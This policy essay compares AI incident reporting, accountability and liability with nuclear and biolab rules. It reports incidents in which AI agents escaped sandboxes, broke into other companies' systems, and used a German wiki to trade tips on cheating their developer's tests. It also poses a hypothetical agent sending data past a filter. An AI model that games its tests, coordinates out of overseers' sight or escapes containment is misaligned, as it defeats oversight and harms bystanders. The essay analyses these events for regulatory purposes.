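| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No regular publication |

SB 53's reporting duty covers every developer above the computing threshold, not only those with large revenues. The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes as limited to harms above fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The second and third are theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, if they cause death or injury. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this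 shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such deception.

In California, a theft of model weights that hurts nobody is not reportable, even though the thief could keep the weights for years. A nuclear operator, by contrast, must report the loss of a barrier around the fuel within eight hours, even if nobody was near enough to the reactor to be hurt.

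New York has the shorter deadline, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, reports that the state brought some key definitions into line with California's. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was closer to the nuclear approach. It would have covered a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, if the event gave evidence of a higher risk of critical harm.

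The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The specific deadlines come from the voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

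None of these regimes has a public log like the NRC's. CalMatters (2025) explains that in California, nobody can get the contents of a report through a records request. State officials can share reports with the legislature and the governor, but may first remove what a company calls a trade secret. Secrecy is reasonable while a security flaw is unrepaired, but after the repair it mainly prevents other developers from learning about the flaw.

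### The German wiki

In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They used it to exchange tips on cheating in the tests OpenAI was giving them, according to Beatrice Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Fortune, 2026). In the separate attack on Hugging Face, the agents had used an internal service for the same purpose.

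OpenAI did not announce the incident. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and found roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Stan (2026) stresses in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that outsiders made the discovery by searching the open web. Raphael Satter of Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

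Would the laws have required a report?

California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. The agents' escape from control did not count because nobody was hurt. Cheating on tests might count as deceiving the developer, but OpenAI would also have had to conclude that messages on an idle wiki showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reaches the same conclusion about the Hugging Face attack. However, it says the law covers only death, injury and catastrophic harm, which leaves out the deception clause. The exemption for tests is also narrower than the article suggests. It covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and a test of hacking ability is not obviously one of these.

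New York's law was not yet in force, so it did not cover the incident. A similar incident in 2027 would probably fall outside the law for the same reasons as in California. The 2025 version might have covered the incident, since the agents plainly acted without a user's request, but OpenAI could have disputed whether it showed a higher risk of critical harm.

The EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, finds that a wiki full of agents fits neither category well, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied. OpenAI nevertheless filed a report with the Commission, which would not tell journalists when the report had arrived. Outsiders cannot judge whether the report was prompt without that date and the date when OpenAI first knew of the incident.

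In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) consider the Hugging Face attack reportable under EU law but warn that future incidents may not be. It is already unclear whether another incident, known as RubyGems, had to be reported. OpenAI sent no formal report about it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require one.

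A rule modelled on the NRC's would have been clearer in all three places. The isolation meant to keep OpenAI's agents apart failed. Under such a rule, the company would have had to report the failure within hours, without having to decide whether anyone had been harmed.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. This process addresses a weakness, since the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July had not heard what another team saw in May. But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still decide not to publish an incident report.

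### Ortega's proposal

Alejandro Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed a mandatory regime modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. It has three phases. Before deploying a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", which is similar to a safety case and argues that the system does not threaten national security. After deployment, the developer would notify a government agency of incidents. The agency would then help to change the developer's safety and security procedures.

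The last phase matters because a report alone fixes nothing, as the unsent instructions at Babcock & Wilcox showed. The written case also helps define which events to report. Once a developer states what will keep a system safe, an event that disproves the statement is a natural candidate for reporting, even if it harmed no one.

However, Ortega's scheme covers systems after deployment, while the wiki and Hugging Face incidents happened during training and testing. Lawmakers could extend the scheme by requiring a similar case for each test environment. One claim in such a case would be that the agents cannot communicate with each other, which the first message on the wiki would have disproved.

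### An attempt that a filter stops

Suppose that during a training run an agent tries to send data to an outside server, against its instructions, and a filter blocks the connection before any data leaves. None of the AI laws would normally require a report, but the nuclear rules suggest that the event should be reported, because it resembles an automatic reactor shutdown, which those rules cover.

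The number of events makes reporting difficult. An American reactor has an unplanned shutdown less than once a year on average, while a large training run could produce hundreds of blocked attempts in a day. If the developer reported each one to a regulator, nobody would read the reports.

The total is still worth knowing. Suppose agents make 500 attempts and the filter stops every one. By the rule for runs without a failure, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the filter misses fewer than about 3 in 500 attempts, or 0.6 per cent. If the next run is ten times as large and produces 5,000 attempts, as many as 30 could get through at that rate. This assumes that the agents do not learn to look for gaps.

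A sensible rule would require the totals in a regular summary and an immediate report in a few cases. Judging how much protection was left, as the precursor programme does, helps to identify those cases. A single blocked attempt should be reported promptly if the filter was the only barrier to the internet, but it can wait for the summary if the machine also had no physical connection. A sudden rise in attempts, or a method that the filter caught only by luck, should also be reported promptly.

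The report should explain why the agent tried. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tracing such events through a chain of causes, including training and design choices and the conditions around the agent. Here the cause might be a task the agent could not complete honestly, combined with an outside address it found in a file. If so, blocking the address would not be enough, because the agent still could not complete the task honestly.

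### Punishment and silence

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misread an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The Federal Aviation Administration then invited pilots to report their errors, but many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the collection of reports. Except in cases of crimes or accidents, NASA removes the names from reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintended violation can usually avoid a penalty.

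Denmark passed a similar law for aviation in 2001. Its air traffic controllers filed about 980 reports the following year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase shows how many incidents the authorities had been missing, but it does not prove that flying became safer.

The same fear probably affects AI companies. In July 2026, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence did not prove they had none. A company that discloses a failure may face hearings and investigations that a rival avoids by hiding its own. The Commission tries to reduce this fear by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But its AI Office both receives the reports and helps enforce the Act, a combination that American pilots distrusted.

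A full amnesty for reported incidents would go too far, because a reckless company could escape punishment by reporting an incident. Regulators can instead punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, so if outsiders discovered one hidden incident in ten, a company would pay at most $100,000 on average for each incident it hid. That would not deter it from hiding an incident that cost more than $100,000 to report.

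A larger penalty and inspectors who could read a company's logs would help. For near misses, a body like NASA's, with no power to fine anyone, could collect reports in confidence and circulate the lessons without naming the company. That anonymity should not cover an attack on somebody else's computers, because the victims need to know whose agents did it.

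## Answering to the public

Public accountability is an organisation's duty to explain its conduct to an outside forum that can question it, judge the answers and impose consequences for bad ones. The forum may be a court, a committee of legislators or a hearing board. This definition is close to the one that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave in 2007. People who live near a plant learn nothing from an incident report that only the regulator sees. Publishing the report informs them but doesn't let them question whoever wrote it.

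OpenAI's six reports on misbehaving models gave outsiders information but no forum, so they made the company more transparent without making it accountable. A company may also answer fully but in private. As Kierans and colleagues point out, the EU AI Act gives only the Commission's AI Office access to a developer's internal documents. A regulator who reads such documents can punish the company, but the public has to trust the regulator, as people living near the Davis-Besse nuclear plant did while the NRC let it run with a hole in its reactor lid.

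### Hearings on reactors

Someone who lives near a planned American reactor can ask for a hearing on its licence. The NRC normally accepts that anyone living within about 50 miles has enough at stake to do so. The challenger must state a specific objection (a "contention") and support it with facts or an expert's opinion. If the licensing board admits the contention, the company has to answer it with evidence, and the board can rule against the licence. In 1984, a challenge by the local League of Women Voters and another citizens' group led a board to refuse a licence for the Byron plant.

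A right to a hearing can matter even if no hearing takes place. After the steam-generator tubes at San Onofre wore out, Southern California Edison planned to restart one reactor at reduced power. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that the plan amounted to a licence amendment, which would entitle the public to a hearing, and in May 2013 a licensing board agreed. Less than a month later, Edison, which also had other difficulties, announced that it would close the plant, citing uncertainty over when the plant could run again.

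Few neighbours can afford the lawyers and engineers needed for a challenge, and Congress has barred the NRC from covering the expense. Secrecy also limits what challengers can ask, because the NRC withholds security plans and commercially valuable design details. A challenger's lawyers may see some of this material, but only if they promise not to share it.

The NRC is speeding up its hearings. They often took years, but a rule from October is meant to finish most within about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). A hearing will start soon after the board admits a contention, without waiting for NRC staff to finish their technical review. The version proposed in March, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), would also require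 challengers to put more of their evidence in their first filing and would reduce the exchange of documents before the hearing. The agency expected these changes to save about $52 million over five years.

An early hearing can influence a design while changes are still cheap. But challengers often find their best arguments in the staff's review, and they will now have to argue before that review is written. The March proposal lets them add an objection later if it rests on materially different information, but an objection raised after a closing date must also meet a stricter test.

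For some licences, including those for new reactors, the law requires a hearing even if nobody objects. These hearings used to come after the staff's review, to confirm that it was adequate, but the NRC wants to move them towards the start and use them to engage the public, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026). A commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), calls the change part of a "deregulatory sprint". Residents will get an earlier chance to speak, but the commissioners may lose their main opportunity to question their staff in public about a finished review.

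The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards publishes its advice and holds most of its meetings in public, so outsiders can watch engineers with no stake in a project question the company and the NRC's staff. The new rule that narrows the committee's reviews will probably mean fewer of these meetings. According to Newsroom America, the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule.

The NRC in turn answers to Congress, which can question the commissioners but seldom overrules them. After Fukushima, NRC staff drafted a rule requiring emergency equipment to withstand newly calculated flood and earthquake hazards. In 2019 a majority of the commissioners removed that requirement because they thought it would cost more than it was worth. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), some members of Congress criticised the final rule, and two senators wrote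 to the chairman for details. The NRC had published the commissioners' reasons, so the senators could dispute them, but the commission did not restore the requirement.

### The neighbours of a laboratory

The NIH Guidelines require a biosafety committee to have at least five members, including at least two who represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. These community members can question an experiment before it starts, but the institution chooses them and the other members can outvote them. For decades, outsiders had to request a committee's minutes to learn what it had discussed, and some institutions sent very little. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post the minutes of new meetings online.

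A public-records request exposed a concealed infection at Texas A&M University. In 2006 a worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock, and the university didn't report the infection, although the select agent rules required it to. Edward Hammond, who ran a small watchdog group called the Sunshine Project, discovered it the next year by requesting documents under the state's open-records law. The CDC then suspended the university's work with select agents, and the university paid a $1 million penalty. Hammond could not have used the open-records law to get documents from a private company. Federal law also stops agencies from revealing which laboratories hold select agents, which makes theft harder but can leave neighbours unaware that a nearby laboratory has them.

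The longest American dispute between a laboratory and its neighbours took place in Boston. In 2003 NIH agreed to pay most of the cost of a building with BSL-4 laboratories that Boston University planned in the South End, a crowded part of the city. Many residents asked why it had to be there. They had more reason to worry in January 2005, when they learned that three of the university's researchers had caught tularaemia the year before while working with a strain they believed was harmless.

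The residents had no vote on the grant, so they sued under environmental law. In 2006 a state judge found the environmental review inadequate because it had not properly considered the release of a contagious pathogen or a site in a less crowded area. In 2007 the state's highest court agreed, and a panel of the National Academies found that a further NIH study was neither sound nor credible.

NIH then commissioned a much larger study, which compared Boston with a suburban site and a rural one. It concluded in 2012 that the risk to the public was very low at all three, and a federal judge accepted the study the next year. The city's health commission, whose permission the university also needed, approved BSL-4 work in December 2017. The work began in 2018, about ten years after construction of the laboratory ended.

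The opponents failed to stop the laboratory, but they forced NIH to answer their question properly on the third attempt. Because of the dispute, the country could not use an expensive laboratory for its main purpose for a decade. A forum with a deadline might have produced the same answer sooner.

Local approval didn't end the arguments. In October 2022 scientists at the laboratory reported that they had given an early strain of the Covid virus the spike protein of the Omicron variant, and that the hybrid killed 80 per cent of the mice they infected. The university's biosafety committee and the city had reviewed and approved the experiment beforehand, but the NIH institute that funded some of the team's work said it had not known about it, and federal officials learned of it from the news. The university replied that the original strain had killed all the mice and that federal money had not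 paid for the experiment.

### Who can question an AI company

Nobody outside an AI company can demand a hearing before a training run, and it would be hard to decide who should have that right. Distance from a reactor is a fair guide to who might suffer from a meltdown, but distance would not have singled out Hugging Face as at risk from OpenAI's agents, because every other business with a server on the internet was just as close to them.

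The public mostly has to rely on the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Developers write these reports themselves and choose most of the tests. California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation. A citizen who doubts a report can write to the company or the attorney general, but neither has to reply.

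Employees can sometimes provide information that a company leaves out, if the law protects them. A 1978 federal law protects nearly everyone who works at an American nuclear plant, including contractors, when they raise a safety concern with their employer, the NRC or Congress. If the employer retaliates, the worker can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages.

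SB 53's own whistleblower protection covers a smaller group, employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The provision may not cover an engineer on a product team who notices an open connection in a sandbox, and it does not cover anyone who goes to a journalist. It does not cover reports to METR either, although contact with METR was part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals. In the EU, the general law on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

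Courts can force a company to produce documents and answer questions under oath. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* lists three cases from 2026. In January, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle a suit alleging that a chatbot had contributed to a teenager's death. In March, a father sued Google over his son's suicide, and the company replied that its chatbot had directed the son to crisis support. In September, British Columbia took legal action against OpenAI, alleging that the company had failed to alert police to threats made on its platform before a mass shooting. All three cases concern products in use. A victim of an escaped agent would have to find out whose agent it was before suing, and Hugging Face did not know that when it announced the attack.

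Polls suggest that Americans want more than this. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80 per cent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, and only 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. But it is easy to choose safety when a survey doesn't specify how much people would have to give up, and the result is weak evidence of which rules they would accept. A poll also doesn't oblige a company to respond, as a summons does.

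| Who can force an answer | Nuclear plant | High-containment laboratory | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | Neighbours, through a licence hearing | Sometimes neighbours, through environmental law; some local authorities | No member of the public |
| During the work | The NRC | Federal inspectors, for select agents; NIH, where it funds the institution | The European Commission; California's attorney general, on narrower grounds |
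| After harm | Victims, in court | Victims, in court | Victims, in court, if they can identify the developer |

### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Liability is the only consequence victims can pursue without a regulator's help. Under ordinary negligence law, they must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Ordinary law can also leave many losses uncovered. After the foot-and-mouth leak at Pirbright, for example, an English court in 2009 rejected claims by farmers whose healthy animals had lost value because of restrictions on moving livestock.

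A company may also be too poor to pay for the harm it causes, which lawyers call being "judgment-proof". If an accident does $100 billion of damage and the company is worth $10 billion, bankruptcy limits what it pays to a tenth of the damage. The company then has less reason to prevent the accident than the full damage would justify.

Congress dealt with both problems for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now covers new reactors licensed by the end of 2065. The reactor's owner bears all liability to the public, even if the designer or a contractor made the mistake. After a severe release, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. Victims therefore know whom to claim from, and the owner cannot delay payment by blaming a supplier.

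The money comes in layers. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 per cent | The same owners | $0.75 billion |
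| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The pool contains 94 operating reactors and one closed reactor at San Onofre, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners pay into it only after an accident causes more than $500 million in damage, and they pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor. Victims of a very large accident could therefore wait more than six years for the last of the money. The pool also gives every owner a financial reason to care how the others run their plants, and INPO's visits and ratings help them check.

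No accident has yet cost enough to require money from the pool. After Three Mile Island, insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't use, and some did. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents. Fukushima caused more than $90 billion in damage. The American limit for a similar accident, in which three reactors at one site release radioactive material, would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims get money faster and more reliably than they would through ordinary lawsuits.

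A rough calculation shows how large the subsidy might be. If an accident at one reactor cost $90 billion, the damage above the cap would be about $73.7 billion. A plant that just met the core damage benchmark, with one core melt in ten leading to a large release, would have such an accident once in 100,000 years:

$73.7 billion × 1/100,000 = $737,000 per year

The average site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for its private insurance, so the free cover is worth about two-thirds of that. If large releases happen only once in a million years, it is worth $74,000 a year. Even the higher figure is less than a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of a large reactor's annual output. A private insurer would charge more than the expected loss because nobody knows the probability well, so the true subsidy is larger, perhaps much larger.

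The liability cap probably does little to make nuclear operators careless, because they would also lose the reactor in a meltdown. AI developers lose less from their own accidents, so more of their incentive to be careful would have to come from liability, and a low cap would do more damage.

### Liability for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed a version of Price-Anderson for frontier AI. A developer would have to carry insurance and would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Trout expects insurers to inspect developers, model the risks and pay for safety research, as nuclear insurers do. Compulsory insurance would also restrain the companies that most underestimate the danger. Without it, they may get ahead of more careful rivals, because they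 would save the premium now and might never have to pay for a disaster.

Trout responds to the charge of subsidy by arguing that bankruptcy already caps what a company pays, so a legal cap well above the company's means, backed by insurance, would increase the amount paid to victims. Suppose a disaster costs $500 billion and the cap is $200 billion, the level above which Trout doubts that a higher cap would make developers more careful. If the developer is worth $50 billion, victims would get $200 billion under the scheme instead of $50 billion. But a developer worth over $1 trillion, such as Google's parent company, could have paid the whole $500 billion, so the cap would be a subsidy of up to $300 billion. The argument is therefore much stronger for start-ups than for the richest developers, unless the cap rises with the company's wealth.

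Insurers would also have to agree on what they cover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which draws on several nuclear liability schemes, predicts disputes over how to define an insurable "AI incident". Instruments can measure a radioactive release, but a company and its insurer could argue for years over whether an agent's behaviour could easily have caused a catastrophe.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, was more concerned with disasters too large for anyone to insure or compensate. In 2024 he proposed treating advanced AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity subject to strict liability. He also wanted courts to award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when a smaller accident showed that a company had risked a much larger one. Suppose a careless practice has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected harm of $10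 million. If the practice also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident, punitive damages of $100 million for that accident would make the company pay $10 million on average, equal to the expected harm.

Weil's proposal suits the attack on Hugging Face better than ordinary compensation does, because the attack seems to have done little damage compared with what a more capable swarm might do. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. A victim who lost $1 million might then collect about $9 million in punitive damages, a small fraction of the amount needed to create the incentive.

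Kierans and colleagues propose capping liability only for AI developers that a federal body certifies as having properly documented their risks and precautions. The proposal cites Price-Anderson as evidence that caps encourage companies to adopt safety standards voluntarily. Price-Anderson is weak evidence for this, because a reactor's owner needs a licence whether or not it wants the cap. A cap would motivate AI companies only if they feared being sued, and they have lost few cases so far.

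Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force. In 1932 an American court found that a tugboat should have carried a working radio, although most tugs did not. A court could similarly find an AI company negligent for lacking a plan to halt dangerous development, because a government standard recommends one, even if its rivals lack one too. This gives promises some value after an accident, but it may also lead cautious lawyers to advise companies to promise less.

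### The same events told as virus leaks

In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026), the virologist Angela Rasmussen retold the AI incidents as virology accidents. She was tired of outsiders saying that her field could not regulate itself. In her story, a novel virus leaks from "Lab 1" and infects hosts in a competitor's laboratory, and another reaches Europe. "Lab 2" also leaks viruses, after boasting that it can make some too dangerous for most people to know about. Two more laboratories then admit to breaches, and the first two say they have had thousands. After each episode, Rasmussen imagines an ordinary person's reaction, which grows from wanting an investigation to demanding that the laboratories stop regulating themselves.

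The story is persuasive because nearly everyone would react that way to the viruses. But Rasmussen wrote the public's lines herself, so the story can't show whether real people apply a double standard. A researcher could test this by giving each version to a random half of a large sample and asking what should happen next. The Gallup result suggests that many people already want stricter rules for AI, in which case the double standard is mostly in the law.

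There are good reasons to treat the cases differently. A virus keeps spreading after the laboratory closes, while the AI agents stopped when staff ended their runs. Infectious diseases kill millions of people a year, and no escaped AI agent is known to have killed anyone. The word "infected" also makes a database break-in sound like an illness.

A fairer version of the story would replace the virus with a bacterium that ruins stored grain, cannot make people ill and dies once the laboratory stops feeding it. Far fewer people would want the laboratory closed, but most would probably still expect an outside inspection before work resumed, especially if the farmers had discovered the leak. OpenAI restarted its tests three days after a security incident without needing anyone's approval. The differences between viruses and agents therefore justify lighter precautions for AI, but they do not explain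 why the company could decide to restart on its own.

Rasmussen describes her field too favourably when she writes that virologists "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". Texas A&M hid an infection, and privately funded laboratories can avoid many of the American rules. Virologists and other scientists have also disagreed for years about who should judge the riskiest virology research. In January 2012 leading flu researchers voluntarily paused experiments on making H5N1 more transmissible, then ended the pause themselves a year later. In July 2014 Marc Lipsitch and others formed the Cambridge Working Group, which wanted to halt the creation of new potential pandemic pathogens until scientists had assessed the risks. Within weeks another group, Scientists for Science, said that such research could be done safely and was already extensively regulated.

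AI companies have entered this dispute by judging other people's research. In September 2026 Dario Amodei published five cases in which researchers had used Claude to modify viruses, including bird flu. Honigsbaum (2026) reports in *Regulate or die!* that Rasmussen accused AI companies of raising fears about "imaginary bioweapons" to avoid scrutiny of their own products. That charge fits Amodei poorly, since he asked for government regulation in the same letter. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, made the stronger objection that a company like Anthropic can decide on its own that a line of research is too dangerous and shut it down. Scientists cut off by Anthropic have no outside body to appeal to, whereas they could at least argue with a biosafety committee that rejected their experiment.

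## The argument for importing the norms, and whether AI is similar enough

Rasmussen's story works on readers who already accept that dangerous work needs outside checks. That intuition is not enough to show that AI companies should adopt the norms of reactors and laboratories. Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants, for example, depends on something like these five premises:

1. Frontier AI development can gravely harm people who never agreed to it.
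2. Where one failure can be that grave, trial and error is not acceptable.
3. What the norms depend on, such as a known operator and a hazard that stays where the operator puts it, is present in AI or can be built.
4. The norms made nuclear and laboratory work safer.
5. The gain from applying them to AI exceeds the cost.

If all five premises hold, AI developers should work under similar norms. The argument fails if any one premise is false, but a premise may be false for some norms and true for others. For instance, the ease of copying a model might make a licensing scheme ineffective without making incident reports less useful. The evidence on the first three premises comes largely from AI itself, while premises 4 and 5 depend on how well the norms have worked in the older fields and how burdensome they have been.

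### Grave harm to bystanders

Few industries warn about their own product as strongly as the AI industry does. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was "deeply unclear" whether its institutions were mature enough to use it.

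In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) recounts how the warnings became more specific in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and said both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Days later, Amodei wrote that AI might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

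Hubinger's figure can be compared with the limits for nuclear plants. A 10 per cent chance over ten years is roughly 1 per cent a year:

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

Everyone alive would then face at least a 1 in 100 chance each year of dying because of AI, about a hundred times the risk that British regulators called intolerable for a member of the public. Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement, not based on an event tree, and it may be far too high. But even if it were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be at the British limit, so Premise 1 doesn't require the estimate to be even close to right. Franzen is not much worried about extinction and is more afraid that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others, who would not have agreed to it either.

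AI companies have a reason to exaggerate the danger, since a technology that might end the world also sounds worth investing in. But such warnings also invite regulation, and Coxon gave up a job. The agents' actions in 2026 are better evidence than any forecast. They broke into the computers of companies that had no part in the tests, and by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Many of these may prove trivial. The confirmed attacks show that AI development can harm people who never agreed to it. They do not show that the harm can be grave, because a stolen password is far less serious than a meltdown.

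In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case against treating AI as an exceptional danger. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as if it were a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Their thesis is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat the technology. The incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence against the description than against the prescription. An agent that gets around its sandbox to attack a stranger is fairly autonomous, but ordinary security measures might still be the right response.

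Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly, because companies have to build products and reorganise work around them. That doesn't mean AI will become dangerous slowly, because, as they pointed out in May 2026 in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after their essay, an attacker doesn't have to reorganise anything. In their view, the danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Their main example is the fuzzer, a program that searches for flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one, but they mostly helped defenders, who had deeper access to their own systems. For biological weapons, they note that an attacker with the right information still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

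They were replying to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, in which the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. By their account, he thinks its risks are abnormal because they emerge without even the developers foreseeing them, and that this justifies extraordinary regulation. They give three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it restricts an activity because of harm that is only anticipated, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these signs an intervention shows, the stronger the justification it needs.

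This test is useful, and some of the norms do better on it than one might expect. Suppose a legislature required companies to get permission before running hacking tests on their most capable models. The rule would be precautionary, although less so since July 2026, but it would burden the companies whose own agents did the damage and go through the normal process. An emergency order against publishing any model's weights could easily show all three signs, since it would burden developers whose models had harmed nobody.

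In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) offered "a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities" in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that AI safety researchers have mostly seen the incidents as a crisis for alignment. Two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* for a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They want resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to become central, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

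So they do not reject premise 1, and they disagree with its supporters mainly about where to put the defences. Resilience helped in July, when Hugging Face detected the attack through its own monitoring before OpenAI noticed it. But a policy that relied on resilience alone would leave bystanders to pay for protection against other people's experiments. Nuclear regulators combine resilience with containment by requiring evacuation plans as well as containment buildings.

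### Learning from failures

OpenAI has long defended a form of trial and error. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. It released the model in stages and published the full version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Sam Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that gradual release gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it. OpenAI also argued that year that no amount of laboratory work can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system.

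This is a good argument about failures that are frequent, visible and limited. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, some customers suffer, but the company hears about it and improves the next version. If the company instead kept its work secret for two years and then released it all at once, people would face a much larger change with no practice in handling it.

It is a poor argument about rare disasters. A company whose every release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster will probably make its first hundred releases without one:

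0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

In that time the company will learn a lot about smaller failures, but this will help prevent the disaster only if the causes are the same. Some mistakes also can't be corrected once the company has learned from them, such as publishing the weights of a model that turns out to help people make weapons. Altman's essay made some allowance for this, stating that the balance of benefits and harms from deployment could shift as models improved, and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans.

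Taken literally, though, premise 2 would have ruled out nuclear power and vaccines, because both improved through failures. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems, so the operators had to improvise to keep it cool. The NRC later wrote detailed fire protection rules, including requirements to separate the cables for backup systems.

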